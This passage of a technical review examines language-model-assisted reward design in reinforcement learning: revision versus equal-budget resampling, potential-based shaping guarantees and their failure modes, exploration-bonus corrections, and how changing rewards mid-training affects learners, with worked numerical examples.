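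But the last column shows that three seeds can establish little. The plateau rule never fired, so removing it changed only the random draws, yet the KeyCorridor result still fell by 53 points. A 29-point rise from removing another rule could easily be noise too. The full procedure's results on KeyCorridor varied by slightly more than 29 points, from 86.7% in the main experiment to 71% here and 55.2% in a five-seed rerun.

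No setting suited every task in tests of other thresholds and trial lengths. Longer trials led to fewer failures on hard tasks, presumably because a learner that starts slowly looks much like one with a bad reward.

### The same prompt for both sides

The main experiment gave the revised rewards an unfair advantage because the first attempt did not have the list. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both sides the same design advice and a full description of the actions and data. Both sides of each pair also had the same first reward function and training seed. The table gives averages over ten pairs for three language models.

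| Model and task | First attempt | Revised | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

Haiku's first attempts scored about 21 points higher on each task than with the original prompt. None of the six differences between first and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

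Five of the six differences are positive and the tests had little power, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that revision does nothing. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved the score in four pairs and left six unchanged. The significance test compares this result with those from randomly swapping the two scores within pairs. Four unequal pairs can be swapped in only 16 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Multiplying by six to correct for the six comparisons gives 0.75, the value that Wang and colleagues report, so this comparison could not have reached significance however large the four gains were.

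Even a significant difference here would have shown only that revising the reward works better than stopping after one attempt. To show that diagnosis helps, the revised rewards have to outperform rewards produced in other ways with the same number of extra attempts.

### Diagnosis compared with drawing more candidates

The simplest alternative to diagnostic revision is to write three independent rewards, try each for 500 episodes and keep the best. With the original prompt, this method reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Diagnostic revision reached 97.6%, 86.7% and 24.3%, but with ten seeds none of the differences was statistically significant.

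The DoorKey-8×8 result is about what chance would predict. First attempts mostly either worked or failed completely, with an average success rate of 58.3%. If 58.3% of rewards work and the rest fail, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or about 93%. Picking the best of three can therefore achieve about the same result without diagnosing why the others failed.

A second alternative used the fuller prompt and matched the diagnostic procedure's maximum of four language-model calls and 4,500 episodes. Haiku wrote two rewards, and the system tested each in a 375-episode trial. Haiku then wrote two revisions using only the numbers, without warnings, and after two more trials the system fully trained the best reward. This procedure averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic revision, but neither difference was significant.

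The procedure without diagnosis may do better because it trains with the best reward it has tested, while the diagnostic procedure trains with the last one it wrote. Nobody has yet compared them when both keep the best tested reward and only one receives warnings.

### Variance from the reward and variance from training

Two runs can end differently because the language model wrote different rewards or because training itself is partly random. If J is the final success rate and f is the reward function, the total variance splits into two parts:

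Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var(J | f)).

The variance in results has two parts. The first is how much the average result differs between reward functions, and the second is how much results vary under the same function. Suppose learners are trained with five reward functions, using the same five random seeds for each. If three functions always lead to success and two always lead to failure, all the variance comes from the reward. If learners succeed on the same three seeds and fail on the other two under every function, all the variance comes from training.

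Wang and colleagues ran this five-by-five design on four tasks, including Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to touch a target:

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes unexplained noise and cases where a reward works only with certain seeds. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for the reward's share of 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

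The split predicts where revision can help. When the reward largely determines the result, a failed trial is good evidence that the reward is bad, and replacing it can make the run succeed. But a good reward may also fail its trial if the result depends mostly on luck, and the rewrite may then be worse. This fits the large gain on DoorKey-8×8 and the lack of one on Hopper. A supervisor could roughly check which case applies by training a failed reward again with a different seed before rewriting it.

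But the same reasoning applies to any method that changes the reward, including drawing a new one at random. When the reward function accounts for a large share of the variation in results, there is something to fix, but diagnosis may not be the best way to fix it. That share also depends on the model that writes the rewards. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of first-attempt results was 47.3 points for Haiku with the original prompt. It was 1.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the fuller prompt, which left almost nothing to revise.

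### Equal budgets in other studies

Researchers in code generation encountered the same problem earlier. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), having language models repair their own programs did not always work better than having them make the same number of fresh attempts, especially when the budget was small. Gideoni and colleagues gave three search methods $20 each on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on four problems. A simple sequential method, which showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat the evolutionary system on six.

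The result can also depend on how one measures the budget. A revision prompt contains old programs and results, so it is longer than a prompt for a fresh attempt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one revision used about six times as many tokens as one fresh program. With equal tokens, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a single geometry problem where repeated edits kept improving the result, it won by 23% to 28%. In reward design, each candidate also needs a training run, whether it is new or revised, so the token gap matters less when simulation takes a lot of compute.

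The best division between new starts and revisions depends on the search method, the task and the total budget, according to *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026).

For rewards, the broadest equal-budget evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. One experiment ran Eureka on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with a budget of 16 candidate rewards, divided into anything from a single round of 16, with no feedback, to 16 rounds of one. The division made little difference on seven tasks. The single round did worst on three that were not already solved: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. It seemed to do best on a fourth, pushing an object, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

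Feedback therefore seems to help on some of the harder tasks, where a supervisor is also most likely to find a stalled learner. It is less clear that the feedback needs to be a detailed diagnosis. The same benchmark tested 30 design choices across several methods, and only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback. Reporting each reward term separately and adding an analysis of the learner's behaviour had no clear benefit, although Eureka did much worse without its term-by-term statistics in its original tests. The disagreement could be due to the benchmark's different tasks or its use of Opus 5, a much newer model than Eureka's GPT-4.

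*PCGRLLM* (2025), which designs rewards for generating game content, found more benefit from detailed feedback. Feedback specific to the generated content produced clear improvements in several rounds, especially early ones, while generic feedback led mostly to minor adjustments.

In the benchmark, revision did not generally make rewards more like the ones experts wrote for the same tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the best reward moved significantly closer to the expert reward in one case and further away in ten. One might expect the rewards to move closer if revision worked mainly by finding and removing errors. Closeness to the expert reward also did not predict how well the policy performed, so comparing a new reward with a trusted one is no substitute for training a policy on the new one.

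## Revisions that leave the goal unchanged

Eureka and LLM-ALSO test a new reward by training policies on it. If the term added to the reward has the right form, a short proof can show before training that exactly the same policies are best for the task and under the training reward. The supervisor can then keep changing the term without changing the goal, as long as the training code meets several conditions that are easy to overlook.

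### Why the shaping cancels

Potential-based shaping gives every state a score, called its potential Φ, and pays the learner the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential in the grid is 0.3 while the learner holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the key adds 0.297 to the reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 0.3, which is 0.297 after discounting, so the learner gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. A flat bonus would reward every pickup, much as the bicycle's reward function rewarded every circle.

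The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the learner passes through states s₀ to s_N, the discounted shaping adds up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, the final term approaches zero because γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The learner cannot influence Φ(s₀), since it is already in s₀ when it first acts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

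Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the shaped reward changes it to Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Klassen points out that the shift is also the same for every policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return on the task falls exactly 0.05 short under the shaped reward.

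The 1999 paper also shows, as a partial converse, that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result. Other terms can still be harmless in a particular environment, but someone has to show that they are harmless there.

### Changing the potential during an episode

The original proof assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change with time:

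F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the learner arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. Each state's potential is fixed on arrival, and the next step subtracts that same number even if the supervisor has since changed it.

In an example path of three states with γ = 0.9, the first and last states have potential 0, and the middle state's potential rises from 1 to 3 as the learner arrives there.

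| How the code computes F | First step | Second step, discounted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the potential per step | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × (0 − 3) = −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Time-indexed form | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (0 − 3) = −2.7 | 0 |
| Potential changes between episodes: earlier episode | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9 | 0 |
| Potential changes between episodes: later episode | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (0 − 3) = −2.7 | 0 |

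In the first row, the learner gains 0.9 for reaching the middle state, then is penalized for leaving it after its potential has risen to 3. If the task's own reward favors this route over a detour by 1, the shortfall of 1.8 makes the detour look better. The time-indexed sum would also be 0 if the potential rose just after the learner arrived, because both steps would then use a potential of 1.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the term left over when each step uses a single version of the potential Φ. A change between steps t and t + 1 leaves γᵗ⁺¹[Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)], which here is 0.9 × (1 − 3) = −1.8.

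A supervisor that changes the potential only between episodes doesn't need the time-indexed form, because each episode uses one version throughout. When thousands of simulated robots train in parallel, their episodes end at different times, so each one would have to keep the old potential until its own episode ended.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that never settle. A learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time it entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the state's distance from the goal, which tends to reward moving away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the learners still found the 41-step route, though more slowly than learners without shaping.

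With several learners, the guarantee is that the set of Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no single agent gains by deviating, stays the same. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-agent coordination game, unshaped agents settled on the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials reached it more often, presumably because the noise made them explore more. LLM-ALSO's shaping term has the potential-based form, so each set of weights its language model proposes defines another potential.

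### Four places where the guarantee can fail

When an episode ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the shaped return unless the final state's potential is set to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first and 109 for entering the second, so the learner prefers the state with no task reward.

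Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. This assumes that the learner also gives the final state a value of zero. Some programs instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), so the final state should then keep its usual potential.

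**Stored experience.** A replay buffer can cause the same 1.8 shortfall even if the potential changes only between episodes. Suppose the buffer holds the first step from the earlier episode in the table, with a reward of 0.9, and the second step from the later episode, with a reward of −3. Q-learning values the start of the path by adding the first reward to the discounted value of the middle state, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.8. The error arises because this calculation combines rewards based on two different potentials, although each episode used only one.

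Recomputing both terms of every stored reward with the current potential solves this, and the path sums to 0 again. If we recomputed only the arrival terms and both stored steps came from the earlier episode, the first reward would become 2.7 and the second would stay at −1, for a total of +1.8. Bahrpeyma distinguishes the two methods and notes that recomputing both terms gives the learner a series of fixed problems, each with the correct best policy, instead of the single time-varying problem that Devlin and Kudenko analysed.

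Keddouri and colleagues saw performance collapse on one task when a language model kept changing the potential's weights. They attribute this partly to the leftover term. But they describe the weights as being updated per episode, which would leave no such term within an episode. The error seems more likely to have come from the buffer, which held 5,000 episodes with their old labels.

**Normalisation.** Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the goal unchanged, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the rewards' spread, which changes during training. If the middle state's potential stays at 3 and the divisor goes from 1 to 2 between the two steps, the learner gains 2.7 but loses only 1.35 after discounting. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 turns 2.7 into 1 and −3 into −1, which leaves a gain of 0.1 after discounting.

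The discount factor in F also has to match the learner's. If a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a learner with γ = 0.99 in effect receives about 1% of a state's potential for every step it spends there. If the potential next to the wall in the grid were 10, the learner would receive about 0.1 per step for waiting there, and it would do better to stay than to fetch the key.

**Approximate value functions.** The proof compares exact returns, but a neural network only estimates them. Devlin and Kudenko's maze learner stored a separate value for each state and action. In a network, correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others, so an estimate that has not yet adjusted to a new potential can distort choices in other states. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed the performance of deep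 reinforcement learning, although the constant should not affect the best policy in a task that never ends.

A supervisor that replaces Φ_old with Φ_new can avoid some of the lag by adding Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s) to each state's old value estimate, because shaping lowers the value of every state by exactly Φ(s). For the middle state, that means subtracting 2. This works only for potential-based revisions, because with other reward terms the shift in value depends on the policy.

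Bahrpeyma also cautions that if a potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or replay buffer, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes those quantities. It does not automatically carry over to the original task.

### Why the right goal may still be out of reach

The proof implies that potential-based shaping cannot give a stalled learner a higher return for one failure than for another over a whole episode. In the grid, every policy that never reaches the goal has a task return of 0 and therefore a shaped return of −Φ(s₀), whether the agent waits at the wall, wanders about or carries the key to the door. Shaping helps by changing the rewards the learner receives during the episode, before its value estimates are accurate.

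Whether that speeds up learning depends on the potential. If Φ(s) equalled the best achievable value of each state, the best action would earn an expected reward of 0 on every step and any other action would earn less, so the learner would only need to look one step ahead. But knowing those values amounts to having solved the task. A potential based on closeness to the goal still penalises every step back towards the key.

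Klassen describes a better kind of potential from the 1999 experiments, in which a learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a final square. If n is the number of subgoals completed and t the estimated number of steps to the final square directly, the potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

With t at 50, this value rises from −45 to −35 when the learner picks up the first flag. A supervisor could make the same kind of revision in the grid by replacing distance with the number of subgoals completed.

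For tabular Q-learning, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting with Q-values of Φ(s), so a bad potential gives the learner bad initial estimates that it has to correct. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of starting values can reproduce a changing potential. A supervisor can therefore redirect exploration late in training by changing the potential, which can help or hurt learning.

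In language-model training, GRPO usually gives one reward to a whole answer. Without discounting, a potential-based term whose potential ends at zero would add the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to every answer in the group. Subtracting the group mean would remove it, leaving the advantages unchanged. To help a stalled GRPO run, the supervisor therefore has to change the ranking of answers, as partial credit did in the factory puzzles.

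### Bonuses, penalties and changed weights

A flat bonus can change the best policy, but one can sometimes limit the damage. Suppose the discounted total of the added rewards always lies between m and M. Let J be the task return, π\* the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy under the revised reward. Since π′ does at least as well as π\* under the revised reward,

J(π′) + M ≥ J(π\*) + m, and so J(π′) ≥ J(π\*) − (M − m).

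In the grid, bonuses of 0.1 for the key and 0.1 for the door, each given at most once per episode, add between 0 and 0.2 to the return. If the best policy for the original task reaches the goal on step 20, its task return is about 0.83, so the best policy under the revised reward has a task return of at least 0.63. A policy that never reaches the goal has a task return of 0, so the best policy under the revised reward still reaches it, though possibly by a slower route.

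With γ at 0.99, even a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key, like the one in Haiku's first reward for DoorKey, can add up to 1. That is as much as the entire reward for the goal, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The same calculation applies to penalties and changed weights. Doubling both one-time bonuses doubles the possible loss to 0.4. Doubling the weight of a potential-based term only doubles the potential, which is safe if the change follows the timing rule. With penalties on a robot's torque or jerky movement, the designer may want a different best policy. The task criterion should then include smoothness, because a test of success alone cannot show whether the revised penalty had the intended effect.

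Another option is to gradually reduce the added reward term to zero. Behboudian and colleagues' PIES method does this at a fixed rate, so the learner eventually trains on the task reward alone. The goal is then guaranteed to be the original one, but the learner still needs enough time and exploration to reach it.

### Correcting bonuses that are not potential-based

Exploration bonuses are rarely written as potentials, because they often depend on everything the learner has seen. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces PBIM, a method that converts such bonuses to potential-based form automatically. PBIM adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. With γ at 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first two of three steps, it subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35, on the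 last step. Discounted to the first step, that equals 1.9, the discounted sum of the two bonuses.

The method requires only that no bonus depends on later actions. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus first, so that late states do not look bad merely because the repayment comes there. Forbes and colleagues tested both versions on DoorKey-8×8 with a bonus that shrinks each time the learner revisits a state in the same episode:

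| Reward | Small bonus: steps to converge | Small bonus: final episode length | Large bonus: steps to converge | Large bonus: final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |

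The large-bonus runs also used a higher γ, which is why the results without a bonus differ. PBIM helped most where the plain bonus often changed the best policy. With the small bonus, it was slower than the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the learner may discover too early that the bonus is worthless in the long run and start ignoring it. If so, the bonus is useful only until the learner values it correctly.

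Long episodes cause a worse problem. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 given at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained with PBIM never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring.

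A more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, can subtract each bonus after a set delay, which avoids the very large final deduction. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), this method can express every potential-based term that preserves the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a delay of one step worked best, but the method still did significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES performed well at first, but its performance declined sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

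Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore developed ADOPS, which changes a bonus only if it would reverse a preference between actions. Suppose one action has a task value of 1.0 and another 0.8, and their expected bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so the learner would prefer the worse action. ADOPS prevents this by cutting the worse action's bonus by slightly more than 0.2. If that action's expected bonus had been 0.2, ADOPS would not have changed it, because the total of 1.0 would still be below 1.1. The total bonus can therefore depend on the learner's actions, which the potential-based form rules out.

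The proof assumes that the task and bonus values are accurate and that the algorithm settles only on stable policies, which are those that no change to a single action in a single state would clearly improve. Early in training the values are inaccurate, so a variant called ADOPES phases in the correction. All the ADOPS variants did significantly better than the earlier methods in Montezuma's Revenge, but only ADOPES significantly outperformed the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

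ADOPS has a weakness when the learner has never succeeded. If all estimated task values are zero, ADOPS treats every action as equally good and raises below-average bonuses to the average. The learner then loses less bonus by taking actions that lead to familiar places than it would under the plain bonus. Phasing in the correction leaves the original bonus nearly intact early in training, when this problem is most likely to matter.

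### Replaced rewards

When a language model writes a new reward, the shaping proof may no longer apply. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same if the new reward is a positive multiple of the old one plus a potential-based term. Other replacements can also preserve it in a given environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the transformations that do so.

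In a small grid, a program can compute the best policies under the original and revised rewards and compare them. This is seldom practical for a robot with continuous movements and a page of generated reward code, so researchers measure task success instead. A trained policy that succeeds at the task may not be the one that scores highest under the new reward, so further training on that reward may still lead to a worse policy.

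## What a changing reward does to the learner

Switching to a better reward can make a learner perform worse for a while, because a learner whose reward is revised mid-run still has the value estimates, stored experience and behavior it formed under the old reward. A warm start can also carry some of these into a new run.

### Old values, old labels and moving targets

Suppose the learner in the grid stands at the wall, where closeness to the goal earns 0.1 per step, and one square further back it earns 0.08. With γ at 0.99, waiting at the wall forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and the square behind it is worth 0.08 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.98. The supervisor then sensibly removes the closeness reward and offers a bonus for the key. Neither waiting nor stepping back earns anything now, but the value function still holds estimates learned from the old reward. PPO therefore computes an advantage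 of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.10 for waiting and 0.99 × 9.98 − 10 = −0.12 for stepping back. Until the value estimates adjust to the new reward, training continues to favour waiting at the wall over stepping back.

Revising the reward can make the value function inaccurate even if it doesn't change which actions are best. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a system to choose experiments, and its rewards shrink as training goes on. The ranking of experiments stays the same, but late rewards are about 1/500 the size of early ones, so value estimates learned early become about 500 times too high.

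A replay buffer has the same problem with its stored rewards. Five hundred episodes after a change, 90% of the episodes in a 5,000-episode buffer still carry rewards from the old rule. If the supervisor changes the rule every episode, the buffer can hold rewards from 5,000 versions of the rule at once.

Old labels are not always harmful, though. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplied new rewards by a slowly growing factor and deliberately left the stored ones unchanged. At 2% per 100,000 steps, for example, rewards would be 22% larger after a million steps. Recent experience then counts for more, and the larger gradients help prevent dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input. Average performance rose by 11.5% on 30 Atari games and by 18.5% on eight simulated robot tasks. Adjusting the growth rate according to the size of recent gradients raised the gains to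 12.6% and 35.2%. These old labels differ from the new ones only in scale, so unlike labels from a faulty closeness term, they don't reward the wrong behaviour.

Value estimates also learn from one another, which slows adaptation. In Q-learning, the target for an action is

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

where θ⁻ is usually an older copy of the network's parameters. As the primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an error in the estimate for s′ can spread backwards to s. Corrections spread the same way, roughly one step each time the program refreshes the older copy. Keddouri and colleagues refreshed theirs every 200 episodes, and on one of their tasks an episode lasted 25 steps. If each target looked only one step ahead, a changed reward could take about 5,000 episodes to work its way through the estimates.

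Learning faster helps only up to a point, because a value function that tracks changes quickly also tracks noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) analyses this trade-off. In the simplest case, an estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. After a sudden change, an estimate with a fraction of 0.1 closes 90% of the gap in 22 updates, while one with a fraction of 0.01 takes about 230. But the faster estimate is also about three times as noisy once it has caught up.

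GRPO avoids some of these problems because it has no value function and normally trains on fresh answers. Doubling every reward also doubles the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The supervisor still has to change the reward only between groups. If it scored half the answers to a question under one rule and half under another, the advantages would partly reflect the change of rule.

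### A learner that has settled down

A learner that has trained for a long time may also have stopped trying new things. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) showed this by moving the goal between opposite corners of a 9 × 9 grid every 300 episodes. This changes the task itself, but the learner has the same difficulty as after a reward revision. Ordinary Q-learning, which explored less and less as training went on, needed an average of 256 episodes to adapt to the first move and did not adapt to later ones within the 300 episodes available.

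The MORPHIN method returned exploration to its maximum when it detected a change, and raised the learning rate when prediction errors were large. It adapted to the first three moves in 136, 175 and 168 episodes. The learners stored values in a table, so ordinary Q-learning cannot have failed because a neural network lost its ability to learn. MORPHIN missed one change in a separate traffic-light experiment, but a supervisor that revises the reward itself does not need to detect the change and can increase exploration at exactly the right time. Increasing exploration makes behaviour more random for a period, which could be dangerous on a physical robot.

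Neural networks can also lose plasticity, becoming less able to learn anything new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: neurons that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar to one another. These don't always occur together, and *AltNet* (2025) notes that the underlying cause remains unknown. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), earlier work on PPO linked the loss of distinct features to larger changes in the policy and, in some settings, to a collapse in performance. The network in a stalled run may therefore be unable to learn from a reward that would have worked well at the start.

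### Satellite scheduling with changing weights

*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) reports one of the strongest results against changing rewards during training. In its experiments, a PPO policy divided a simulated satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward combined data rate, fairness and penalties for lost service, full queues and switching. A second system monitored the traffic and chose new weights for these terms when a CUSUM detector found that the traffic pattern had changed.

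On three unfamiliar traffic patterns, the results were as follows:

| How the weights changed | Data rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 342.1 |
| About every 198 steps, to weights chosen for each pattern | 103.3 ± 96.8 |
| At most every 1,000 steps, with gradual transitions | 34.7 |

Li concludes that changing the weights hurts PPO regardless of their quality, because the value function has to converge again after each change. The gap between the first two rows is too large to be noise, since the standard error of the second is about 34 over eight seeds. But the two systems differed in the weights themselves as well as in how often they changed. For one traffic pattern, the frequently changing system had a target weight of 0.96 on the switching penalty, while the nearly constant system kept that weight between 0.004 and 0.042.

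The higher weight came from short tests. Li raised one weight at a time by 20% and trained for 50,000 steps, and a higher switching penalty increased the data rate by up to 157 Mbps. These tests do not show that a weight of 0.96 is good for a run ten times as long. The missing comparison is a run that uses the supposedly better weights and never changes them. If that run also did badly, the weights would be the cause.

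On familiar traffic, Li's own results don't fit the conclusion:

| How the weights were chosen | Changes in 500,000 steps | Data rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 330.7 ± 42.1 |
| Rules | 4 | 342.8 ± 38.5 |
| Small neural network | 5 | 357.9 ± 47.2 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 7 | 192.4 ± 71.8 |

The neural network scored 27 Mbps above the fixed weights. With three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 36 Mbps if the runs were independent, so this is no evidence that adaptation helped. It does show that five changes in 500,000 steps need not do visible harm. That is one change per 100,000 steps, about 500 times less often than in the system that collapsed.

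The language model's result is also hard to explain by the number of changes, because it made only two more than the neural network and did far worse. On unfamiliar traffic it made nine or ten changes and reached 45.3 ± 43.0 Mbps. Li attributes this to oscillation, because the model's weight on lost service alternated between about 0.005 and 0.50. But in the plotted run, the neural network kept that weight between 0.94 and 1.57, so the language model's weights were mostly much lower as well as less steady. Such a small penalty may well have been too weak to stop the satellite from losing service.

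The slow, smoothed version reached a data rate of 34.7 Mbps, against 82.6 for unrestricted switching in the same comparison. This is also puzzling, because slower changes should have helped if outdated values were the whole problem. The delayed weights may no longer have matched the traffic. Li also says that PPO needs a nearly constant reward for thousands of steps, and by that standard an interval of 1,000 steps is short. The difference may instead be noise, since spreads elsewhere in the study were as large as 97 Mbps.

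A programming error caused similar failures earlier in the project. The language model sometimes supplied negative weights for terms that the program already subtracted, which turned penalties into rewards and cut the data rate to below 50 Mbps. The error went unnoticed for four rounds of experiments. A supervisor should check the sign of every term before attributing a collapse to instability.

### Cooperative agents and noisy weights

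Keddouri and colleagues tested changing potentials on three cooperative games, with five seeds each. The games were Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding; a version of Level-Based Foraging; and a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines. A language model translated an operator's instruction into five weights between 0 and 5, and the weighted features made up the potential.

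In the naive version, the system asked the language model for new weights before every episode. The instruction changed on a schedule, and the model's answers also varied a little from one request to the next. Keddouri and colleagues compared this with two remedies. The first divided training into phases and kept the weights fixed within each. The second used an exponential moving average:

new weight = 0.2 × proposed weight + 0.8 × previous weight.

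The table gives average success rates after 100,000 episodes of training with QMIX.

| Method | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Fixed within phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Moving average | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The collapse on Simple Spread occurred with every seed, and success never exceeded 18%. The shaping term was only about 5% as large as the task reward, so it didn't cause the collapse by overwhelming that reward.

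The moving average probably helped by removing noise, not by giving the learner time to adapt to new instructions. If a proposed weight jumps from 1 to 5, the averaged weight reaches 1.8 after one episode and 4.6 after ten, which is almost immediate compared with a buffer of 5,000 episodes. But if the language model's proposed weights vary independently around the right value, averaging cuts their standard deviation to about a third. Neither remedy relabels the buffer, so a moderate amount of outdated experience evidently did not prevent learning.

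The factor of 0.2 came from a single-seed test in which neighbouring values gave very different results. Final success on Simple Spread was 42% with a factor of 0.1, 86% with 0.2, 57.5% with 0.3 and 85% with 0.5. That pattern looks more like chance than a real optimum, though the five-seed results support using 0.2.

Keddouri and colleagues explain the differences between games by how well the agents do without shaping:

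- In the essential regime, the agents almost never succeed without shaping, so even unstable shaping helps. Their example is foraging.
- In the augmentative regime, the agents already do fairly well, so shaping can help but noise can ruin what they have learned. Their example is Simple Spread.
- In the supplementary regime, the agents succeed nearly every time, so shaping has little to add. Their example is the StarCraft battle.

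This is a sensible hypothesis, but each regime is represented by only one game. The games also differ in episode length, number of inputs and how often they give rewards, any of which could explain the results. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the difficulty of a single game, for example by enlarging the foraging grid.

A follow-up test that replaced QMIX with VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' separate values, gives some reason for doubt. On Simple Spread, success was 80.0% without shaping, 75.2% with new weights every episode and 81.6% with the moving average. The agents were again fairly good without shaping, but the collapse almost disappeared, and the remaining difference was well within the variation between seeds. The learning algorithm seems to matter at least as much as the regime.

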